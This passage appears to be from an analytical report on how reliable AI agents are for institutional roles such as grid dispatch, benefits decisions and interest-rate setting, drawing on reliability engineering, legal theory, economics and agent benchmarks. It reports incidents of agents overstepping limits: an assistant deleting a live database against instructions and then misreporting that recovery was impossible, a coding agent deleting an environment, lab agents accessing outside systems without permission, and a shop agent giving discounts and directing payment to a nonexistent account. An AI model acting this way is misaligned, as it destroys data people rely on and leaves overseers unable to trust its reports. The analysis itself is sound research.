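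Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of lasting another 1,000. Its makers' good record adds only limited confidence. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, the same reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable enough. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Even a team that achieved the highest reliability would not know it until the program had been in use for a very long time.

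Computers have since made testing much faster. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. But engineers may still doubt whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all software, since a nuclear shutdown program of a few lines is much easier to assess than air traffic control. Rob Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, is more hopeful about particular cases. He argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one case that matters, though probably not in all.

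Regulators have responded by requiring tests to prove less. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 occasions. Engineers can support a claim of that failure rate by testing the software on 30,000 occasions without a failure, and can add separate protection if they need more reliability. The FAA acknowledges that complete testing of complex systems may be impossible and accepts disciplined development methods instead. It also considers assigning a probability to crew errors infeasible.

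A defender of AI control can fairly point out that testing never proved a one-in-a-billion failure rate for pilots or flight software either. The case for existing flight software rests on other evidence, such as simple designs, traceable requirements and long service by similar products. Nobody can yet inspect a large neural network the way an engineer reviews a short control program, and creative systems are valuable partly because their solutions differ from earlier ones. The case for such a system would therefore have to depend more on testing. That is a reason to keep it away from tasks where one mistake could be catastrophic, but not from tasks where testing can show that it meets the reliability target.

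#### Changes after the test

A test without failures is evidence about only one version of a system. If engineers later repair a fault, they may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. The IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 20% were caused mainly by changes made after the equipment entered service. Another 44% were caused mainly by faulty specifications, which testing against the specification would not have revealed.

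If a supplier updates an AI dispatcher every month, each version runs for about 730 hours. If a version never fails in that time, the rule of three supports a claim that it fails less than once every 243 hours, or about ten days. Twenty years of months without a failure would not improve that figure unless there were some other reason to count one version's record as evidence about the next.

An engineer who replaces one pump in a waterworks can often test the new pump and rely on the waterworks' past record for everything else. Programmers can sometimes do the same by keeping parts of a program separate. Retraining a neural network, however, usually changes numbers throughout it, so it is hard to tell which behaviour has stayed the same. An agent that learns on the job becomes a new version with each lesson. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure rate varies with time needs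 even more testing than a stable one, because testers must measure the rate at each stage. An AI that learns in service may therefore be harder to justify in a safety-critical role than a frozen one, even if the learning improves it.

### Predictability in law and administration

A benefits office could test an AI much more easily than an airline could. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly, which would include an AI tested on an office's old files. If the office knows the correct outcomes of 30,000 past claims and an AI decides them all correctly, the office can infer an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for similar claims. At five seconds a claim, the test would take less than two days. Present AI agents might well fail it.

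Even an AI with a perfect score would also need to be predictable, because people use the law to plan. A benefits claimant deciding whether to take a part-time job, for example, needs to know how much the office will reduce her payment if she earns wages. An AI that set the deduction afresh each month might be fairer on average than any published table, but she could not work out in advance whether the job was worth taking.

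The German sociologist Max Weber made this kind of calculability central to his account of modern administration in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. He described a bureaucracy as deciding by calculable rules and without regard to the person. Someone building a factory depends on this, since the investment pays off only if taxes, permits and contracts work as expected for years. Weber contrasted bureaucracy with what he called kadi justice, after the Islamic judge, in which a judge weighs each case on its merits without general rules. Historians consider this description unfair to Islamic courts, but the category is useful here. An AI that considered every claim afresh, however wisely, would be deciding cases in the same way.

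Weber also thought that calculable law served people with property, while the poor often wanted officials to look at their actual situation. An office may therefore have to balance predictability against other benefits.

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek defined the rule of law as government under rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee with fair certainty how officials will use their coercive powers. Sometimes having a rule matters more than what the rule is, as with which side of the road people drive on. His argument is strongest where the state can take something away, and weaker where, for example, a research council awards an unexpected grant.

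The fullest list of requirements comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he imagined a well-meaning king named Rex who tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight different ways. Turned round, the failures give eight requirements:

1. There are general rules, and officials do not decide each case from scratch.
2. Officials publish the rules.
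3. The rules apply to future conduct and not to the past.
4. People can understand them.
5. They do not contradict one another.
6. They do not demand the impossible.
7. They do not change so often that nobody can follow them.
8. Officials act as the published rules say.

Several of the surprises described earlier would violate these requirements. An agent that rewrites its own instructions changes the rules without publishing them, and random draws can lead to different decisions on identical claims. A search that finds a profitable reading of a vague regulation in effect applies a rule that nobody knew about when they acted.

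Fuller thought that a total failure on any one requirement would leave a country without a legal system, but that governments meet the requirements only in part, sometimes for good reason. A retroactive law, for example, can repair the damage from a badly drafted one. By that standard, an occasional lapse would not disqualify an AI.

He also separated law from management. A manager can direct subordinates without following general rules and can depart from earlier directions when circumstances change. A dispatcher telling a power station to raise its output is much closer to a manager than to a judge. The station's operators need clear instructions that they can carry out, but they have no grounds for complaint if today's instruction differs from yesterday's. The objection from the rule of law therefore applies fully to a benefits office but only weakly to a control room.

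#### The duty to give reasons

Many legal systems also require officials to explain individual decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the United States Supreme Court held that an agency must give people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments, and that the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence for the decision. In the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the right to good administration includes the administration's duty to give reasons for its decisions.

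A claimant who is given a reason knows what to contest. Giving a reason also constrains the office, because if it refuses one person for having savings above a limit, it will have to explain itself if it pays the next person with the same savings. A language model can write a fluent justification for either outcome, and officials can rationalise too, so the text alone proves little. The stated reason must also decide the next similar case in the same way, which an office can test by changing details that ought to make no difference and seeing whether the decision changes. An AI that passed this test would satisfy a good part of the duty to give reasons. Rivelli's whimsical controller could not, since it would have no rule to state.

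### Rules against discretion

An authority that is free to choose its actions can cause harm even if it makes no errors and wants only what the public wants. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using inflation as one of their examples.

Suppose unemployment settles at 5% whenever inflation is what people expected when they agreed their wages. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, because it makes labour cheaper than employers had planned for. The central bank would like zero inflation and 3% unemployment, and it measures its loss by the squared distance from each. With π for inflation, π<sup>e</sup> for expected inflation and *u* for unemployment,

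$$u=5-(\pi-\pi^e),\qquad \text{loss}=\pi^2+(u-3)^2$$

If the bank follows a rule of zero inflation and people believe it, unemployment is 5% and the loss is 4. Once people have agreed their wages on that basis, though, a bank that is free to abandon the rule will raise inflation to 1%, because this lowers unemployment to 4% and the loss to 1 + 1 = 2.

People notice, and next year they expect 1%. The bank's best choice is then 1.5%, and after that 1.75%. The process ends at 2%, where the bank no longer gains by exceeding expectations. Unemployment is back at 5% and inflation is 2%. Although the bank chose the best available action every time, the loss is 4 + 4 = 8, twice what it was under the rule.

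An AI that worked out the best interest rate anew at each meeting would cause the same loss, however well it calculated, because the loss comes from people correctly foreseeing what the central bank will choose. If the AI were so inventive that nobody could foresee its choices, people would have to agree wages by guesswork, which is harmful in other ways.

However, the argument is against the freedom to choose again, not against AI. A bank could bind an AI to a rule, and a fixed program might keep a promise more credibly than a governor who faces an election. The argument also does not favour rigid rules everywhere. Suppose that after people have agreed their wages, a shock raises unemployment by four points in half of all years and lowers it by four points in the other half.

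| Policy | Average inflation | Loss without shocks | Average loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation is always zero | 0% | 4 | 20 |
| The bank chooses freely each year | 2% | 8 | 16 |
| Inflation moves by half the size of the shock, and is otherwise zero | 0% | 4 | 12 |

With shocks this large, free choice works better than the rigid rule because the bank can soften a bad year. A rule that sets the response to a shock in advance works better than either, but writing it requires someone to have foreseen what kind of shock would come.

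### Where institutions want discretion

Legislators cannot foresee every case, and legal systems have long allowed for this. Aristotle held that laws are general and that equity corrects them where they give a wrong result. English courts forbid some public bodies to apply their own policies without considering exceptions. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a government board gave investment grants but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost roughly £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the board to keep its policy, provided it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

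That proviso is difficult for a fixed program, which can use only the facts its designers gave it a place for. This is one reason rigid automation has done serious harm in benefits offices. A language model can at least recognise when an unusual letter raises a new point. That does not by itself show that the model should decide the point, since a clerk can recognise it too and pass the letter to a superior.

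Emergencies call for discretion because there is no time to change the rules. American flight rules let a pilot depart from them as far as an emergency requires, and the regulator may ask for a written report afterwards. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent to firms that were not banks under a clause for "unusual and exigent circumstances". It had made no loans under that clause since the 1930s. In both cases the rules specify who may depart from them and when. An AI system that decided for itself that an emergency had begun would have much wider power.

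Institutions most openly want surprise when they face new problems. A research council that funded only predictable results would be wasting its money. Since 2014, European procurement law has let public bodies pay a company to develop something that is not yet on the market and then buy it. Even here, the freedom mostly applies to results. Applicants still expect the council to publish its criteria and deadlines and to treat everyone alike, so a creative system could suggest unusual projects without also inventing how the council chooses between them.

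How much inventiveness a job can bear therefore depends on several things at once. Speed decides whether anyone can check a decision before it takes effect. Reversibility decides whether a later check is any use. Interest rates are a mixed case: a committee can reverse its decision at the next meeting, but by then people have borrowed and hired on the strength of it. They are also hard to test in advance, since the correct answers to past decisions remain in dispute. A rough comparison for ordinary conditions looks like this:

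| Function | Speed | Reversibility | Tolerance of error | Need for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch | Minutes, and fractions of a second for automatic protection | Operators can often undo a switching action, but not the harm from a blackout | Very low for safety limits, higher for cost | Low in daily operation, higher when designing schedules |
| Benefit decisions | Days to weeks | Back-payment repairs some harm, but not an eviction in the meantime | Low, because each error falls on one household | Low, except in hardship cases |
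| Procurement | Weeks to years | Low once both sides have signed | Moderate for price, low for equal treatment of bidders | Moderate, and high when the product does not exist yet |
| Interest rates | Weeks between meetings | The rate is easy to reverse, its effects and lost credibility are not | Moderate for small errors, low for large ones | Low in normal times, high in a crisis |
| Research funding | Months | Fairly high, since grants end after a few years | High for failed projects, low for biased selection | High |

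## How reliable AI agents are at present

Benchmarks for AI agents usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt. Two different agents can both score 90%. One succeeds at every task nine times out of ten, while the other always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. A benefits office would find the second agent more useful, because it could find out which kinds of claim the agent gets wrong and give those to a clerk. The first agent would make mistakes on every kind of claim, and a claimant who applied again might get a different decision.

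### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced a measure that tells these two agents apart. Pass^k is the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If testers run each task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, they estimate it as

$$\text{pass}^k=\text{average over tasks of }\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

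Four successes in five attempts, for example, contain six successful pairs out of ten possible pairs, so pass^2 for that task is 60%.

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each task and its attempts are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of completing a given task eight times in a row. If it instead always fails the same 10% of tasks and always completes the rest, it completes 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. Real agents fall between these two cases. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of a set of shop tasks per attempt and 25% of them eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 2%.

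An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance that *at least one* of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits an agent that designs systems, as in the scheduling experiment, where an evaluator threw out the bad programs and one good program was enough. When an agent operates a system, every attempt takes effect, so pass^k is the better measure.

Models can rank very differently depending on whether they are measured by the tasks they complete at least once or the tasks they complete every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which agents attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20, the share of tasks completed on all 20 attempts, was only about 18%. It would be very useful for generating proposals that someone could check, but unreliable for routine work without supervision.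 Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second with 46.9%, although it ranked only fifth on single attempts, with 58%.

The older GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 12%. From GPT-5.2 to Astra, the single-attempt success rate rose by about a quarter, while pass^20 roughly quadrupled. These pass^20 figures are estimates and are probably a little high, since GPT-5.2 completed only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs. Even the best agents were unreliable on more than half of the tasks.

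An agent may also be dependable for one kind of decision and erratic for another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, sorts its tasks into classes such as "go" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on the "go" tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on the "stop" tasks. In one class, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right three times in a row, and the best agent did so on only 11% of the tasks. An average over all the classes would hide these differences, but a grid operator would care a great deal whether an agent failed when it should have gone ahead or when it should have stopped.

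### How reliability has changed

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. The other was the airline part of *τ-bench*, from which they kept only 26 of the 50 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

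- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task. Each agent attempted each task five times.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when conditions change. The team reworded each task in five ways, changed data formats, and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success. Agents rated their own confidence after finishing.
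- *Safety* is how often an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results. Another language model judged this.

The measure for consistent outcomes shows that an agent can be reliable without being right. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36, while one that succeeds in all five or fails in all five scores 1. The score is therefore useful only alongside the agent's accuracy.

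Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying their own wrong answers, and some of the latest were worse. Agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models broke fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is discouraging for uses such as administering benefits.

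Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. If so, some of the inconsistency comes from the same breadth that makes a system inventive. The researchers accept that varied methods may be welcome in creative work, and they let users leave consistency of method out of the score. An auditor who has to establish how an office reached its decisions could not disregard it so easily.

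An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, so enough capability would eventually make agents reliable. Short of that point, a higher success rate doesn't guarantee consistency, because a model can move from 50% to 80% either by becoming fairly good at everything or by mastering more tasks completely. The business tasks suggest that some recent models have done the latter. Rabanser and colleagues tested neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5, so the slow progress they found may already have sped up for some developers. Their evidence is also narrow, because they used one set of surrounding software for each benchmark and only 26 airline tasks, each of which moves an agent's score by almost four points.

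### Time horizons

An agent can also be described by the length of task it can manage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has skilled people do each task in its suite and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's chance of success is 50% on this curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human time measures how difficult a task is and has little to do with how long the agent works on it, since agents are often several times faster than people.

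Institutions need far better odds than 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out the horizon for other success rates. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has come. Its chance of completing a task then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *h* as its half-life. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success *S* and the horizon for a required success rate *p* are

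$$S(t)=2^{-t/h},\qquad t_p=h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The model also implies that an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

METR said in May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, that its current task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By Ord's formula, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate would have a horizon of about 5 hours at 80%, 14 minutes at 99% and 83 seconds at 99.9%.

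Measured 80% horizons have tended to be shorter than the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes when it first appeared on the chart, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The formula would put its 80% horizon at about an hour and a half, but METR measured 27 minutes. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where a constant failure rate would imply 5 hours.

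In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added a second number, *a*, to the formula:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^a}$$

If *a* is 1, this is the old model. If it is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. METR itself fits another curve, which in its simplest form is 1/(1 + *t*/*h*). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the three curves give these horizons:

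| Required success | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*a* = 0.6) | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 58 seconds |

The data do not show which of the last two curves is right, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them. It would need many more very short tasks to do so, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. The time horizon is therefore least informative at the success rates that matter most to a dispatcher.

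#### Whether agents settle down during a task

A falling failure rate would help with long jobs, since an agent that had survived the first few hours would be less likely to fail in the next one. But the rate may fall because hard tasks tend to fail early and leave the easier ones behind, an explanation Ord had already raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half a half-life of 10 hours. About 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, 22% of the survivors fail in the second, and 16% of those that remain fail in the third, even though the agent's failure rate on each kind of task stays constant.

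*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of this kind, however well measured, can distinguish the two explanations. Even a failure rate that *rises* during each task could produce the same curve. Repeated runs give some further information. An agent with a constant failure rate is exactly as likely to complete one task on both of two runs as to complete a single task of the same kind that is twice as long. In one release of METR's data, the five leading models succeeded on both runs more often than this comparison predicts. This is evidence against a falling failure rate, but it rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in METR's newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The time a task takes people may also be only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine.

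METR's runs show that agents are more likely to fail on some tasks than on others of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Zhao, citing other researchers' work, reports that across all models, every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A trial period in an institution could therefore identify many of the tasks an agent cannot do, provided the work stayed the same afterwards.

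Splitting work into shorter tasks may help less than any of the curves suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a manager who split a half-hour task into two-minute tasks might gain little reliability.

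### From test suites to real work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can check. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

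OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. By comparison, an agent with a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite should complete well over 80% of tasks that long. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

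Naam used such figures to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He argues that benchmarks have badly misled forecasters. Part of the gap between his estimates and the benchmarks comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside a company. Naam also had to allow for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible requests. His figures are rough, but METR's own warnings also suggest that benchmarks overstate how well agents do in practice.

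In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, including some for work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and when models graded philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Deciding a hardship claim at a benefits office is more like these tasks than like debugging a program, because nobody can look up the right answer.

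#### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a longer job in an experiment called Project Vend. For about a month, the model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers by chat. It was told to make a profit, but it lost money. It did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and it gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount although they made up about 99% of its customers. It also told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.

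In a second phase later that year, the two companies used newer Claude models, better software for tracking stock and costs, and a second agent as chief executive. Few weeks then ended in a loss. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check a product's price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer. This supports Rivelli's point about checklists, but it also shows that a language model can work under them. The chief executive, also a Claude model, helped less because it often approved the generous treatment of customers that it was meant to prevent.

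The shop remained easy to exploit. In a separate trial in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving goods away, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. These were small experiments, and many of the customers were trying to trick the agent for fun. People who deal with a procurement or benefits office have stronger motives to trick an agent.

#### Damage to working systems

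Coding agents have done more serious harm because they had access to systems that people depended on. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an AI assistant made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to change anything. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives. The assistant then wrongly told the customer that nobody could restore the data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses during development from live ones, so that protection no longer depended on the agent obeying an instruction.

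In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that part of Amazon's cloud service had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error. It said that an employee had broader permissions than intended, that any other tool or a person could have caused the same problem, and that the fault affected only one cost-reporting service in one region. Both accounts may be true, since the excessive permissions explain how the change was possible but not why it was made.

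In several incidents in 2026, AI laboratories' own agents accessed outside computer systems without permission. These incidents add to the worries about autonomous agents that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes. They are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many comparable jobs went well. But they show that agents with good benchmark scores can ignore an explicit instruction, and that the damage depends heavily on what the agents have permission to do.

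### Making reliable systems from unreliable parts

An institution does not have to rely on a single run of a single agent. Engineers have long built dependable machines from parts that fail, and the mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of how to do this in the 1950s. In his scheme, several copies of a circuit do the same calculation, and another component outputs the majority answer. That component can also fail, so the machine can never be more reliable than its last part. But if the parts are reliable enough, errors need not accumulate from one stage to the next.

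Suppose three AI agents each judge a claim wrongly 1% of the time and the office follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx0.0003$$

or 0.03%, about a thirtieth of the error rate of one agent. Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's errors have a cause that misleads all three at once, such as an ambiguous form. The shared errors alone come to 0.1%. The other errors, at 0.9% per agent, add about 0.02%, so the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. That is four times as often as with independent errors, although nine errors in ten are still independent. Extra agents would hardly help, because however many there were, the rate could not fall below 0.1%.

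#### A million steps without an error

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took voting much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got 1% of moves wrong would usually make its first mistake within a few hundred moves.

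They split the puzzle into single moves and had a language model answer each one afresh, again and again, until one answer was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, then with a required lead of *d* votes the wrong answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^d}$$

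When the model is right on 99% of moves, requiring a lead of three votes lets through about one wrong move in 970,000, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four reduces wrong moves to one in 96 million and raises the chance to 99%. Even if the model were wrong on one move in ten, a lead of eight would be enough. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a puzzle ten times as long would need a lead one vote larger with that weaker model.

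The calculation works only if the right answer is the model's most likely answer at every step. Suppose that at one difficult step the model chooses correctly 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%. If an answer needs a lead of four votes to be chosen, the right one wins only 16% of the time, so voting makes the model less accurate at that step. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that averaging o4-mini's answers reduced the scatter but left the bias unchanged. Voting would therefore help a model like Kimi K3, which can complete most tasks some of the time, more than one that fails on the same tasks every time.

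The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting. The researchers told the model which strategy to follow, the model could see the full position that each move depended on, and nothing else moved the discs. A benefits claim does not divide into a million identical steps, and a power grid changes while the votes are being collected. Some parts of an institution's work do resemble the puzzle, such as applying a fixed table of deductions, but an ordinary program would get the right answer there without a vote.

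#### Models that make the same mistakes

Using different models for the votes does not fully solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, choosing at random among the three wrong ones would produce a match about 33% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design made the same errors more often.

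Models that were individually more accurate made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes overlapped more, so adding a second model helps less as models improve. The 27 programs that Knight and Leveson compared had a similar weakness, failing on the same inputs even though people had written them separately. Part of the overlap among models comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a multiple-choice test may not represent what agents do in an office. Still, an office that assumed its agents' votes were independent would almost certainly underestimate its error rate.

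Letting the agents discuss a case before they vote may make matters worse. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) sets out a mathematical theory of when networks of agents correct each other's gaps, but it excludes general debate between language models because messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong. One persuasive mistake could turn several independent votes into a single shared error. Separate votes avoid this, and when they split, the office learns that the case is doubtful and can send it to a person. It gets no such warning when the agents share an error, because they all agree.

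Voting also tends to discard new ideas along with errors, because it rejects any answer that most agents don't propose, and a good idea that nobody foresaw will often come from only one agent. If one agent in five finds a better way to reroute power around a damaged line, the other four will outvote it with the conventional answer. An evaluator that measures each proposal, like the one in the scheduling experiment, can keep the unusual answer when it is better, but only if it can measure the result before anyone acts on it.

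## How errors spread through connected systems

If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, one household suffers and the other offices carry on as before. But a wrong switching decision on a power grid can black out a whole region, because every line and generator reacts to the others. The harm an AI's odd decision can do therefore depends on the surrounding system as well as the decision itself.

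In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow identified two properties that make a system dangerous when combined. In a system with *complex interaction*, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a system with *tight coupling*, each step quickly sets off the next, leaving too little slack for anyone to intervene. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a strange decision in one department may take a year to cause problems in another. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, so workers can see why it stops. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have a serious accident from time to time, however careful its operators are. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse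 by adding interactions of their own.

### The blackout of 1965

A safety device started the blackout that hit Ontario and the north-eastern United States on 9 November 1965.

1. A relay at a hydroelectric station in Queenston, near Niagara Falls, guarded one of five lines that carried power north towards Toronto. Engineers had set it two years earlier to disconnect the line above a certain load, and demand had grown since then. A small rise in the flow of power tripped it.
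2. The line's load moved to the other four lines. This overloaded them, and within about three seconds their relays had disconnected them too.
3. The generators at Niagara were still producing power that could no longer go north, so it surged into New York State.
4. The surge overloaded lines there, and protective equipment split the grid into separate islands.
5. Most islands had less generation than demand. Their generators slowed down and then shut off to protect themselves.

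*The High Risk of Centralization* (PJ Media, 2025) reports that about 30 million people lost power across some 80,000 square miles and that the repair took 12 hours. The relay worked exactly as engineers had set it, though the column blames the outage on misprogramming. Every device in the chain was deterministic, and most worked correctly.

The loss of one power line can be harmless on one day and disastrous on another, depending on how heavily the other lines are loaded. If five identical lines share a load and one trips, each of the others has to carry a quarter more. Lines that were running at 75% of their limit rise to 94% and hold, but lines that were running at 85% rise to 106% and all trip. Grid planners now generally require enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the loss of any single component. A search program that minimises cost would use up this reserve unless a rule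 prevented it.

Software can be just as tightly coupled. The Week's *Blackouts* recounts how, in November 2025, a file at the web security company Cloudflare unexpectedly doubled in size, spread across the company's network and crashed it, taking down services from ChatGPT to the New Jersey transit authority's app. If Cloudflare had sent the file to a few machines first, most of the network would probably have kept running.

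A large outage is not evidence that an AI caused it. In November 2026, American flights stopped nationwide, and Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple all had breakdowns within a few days. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, repeated an unnamed contact's suspicion that AI tools had overwhelmed older systems. The organisations themselves reported ordinary faults, including a new router at the aviation regulator and a software bug at the bank. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* reports that a bug from July left more than 80% of one group of Microsoft's servers unresponsive.

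### Organisations that rarely fail

Perrow's theory has trouble explaining organisations that meet both of his conditions and still have few serious accidents. Starting in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied American air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the Navy's aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's flight deck, crews constantly tell one another what they are doing, several people check the same thing, and even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. When the deck gets busy, decisions pass from the most senior person to whoever knows most about the problem.

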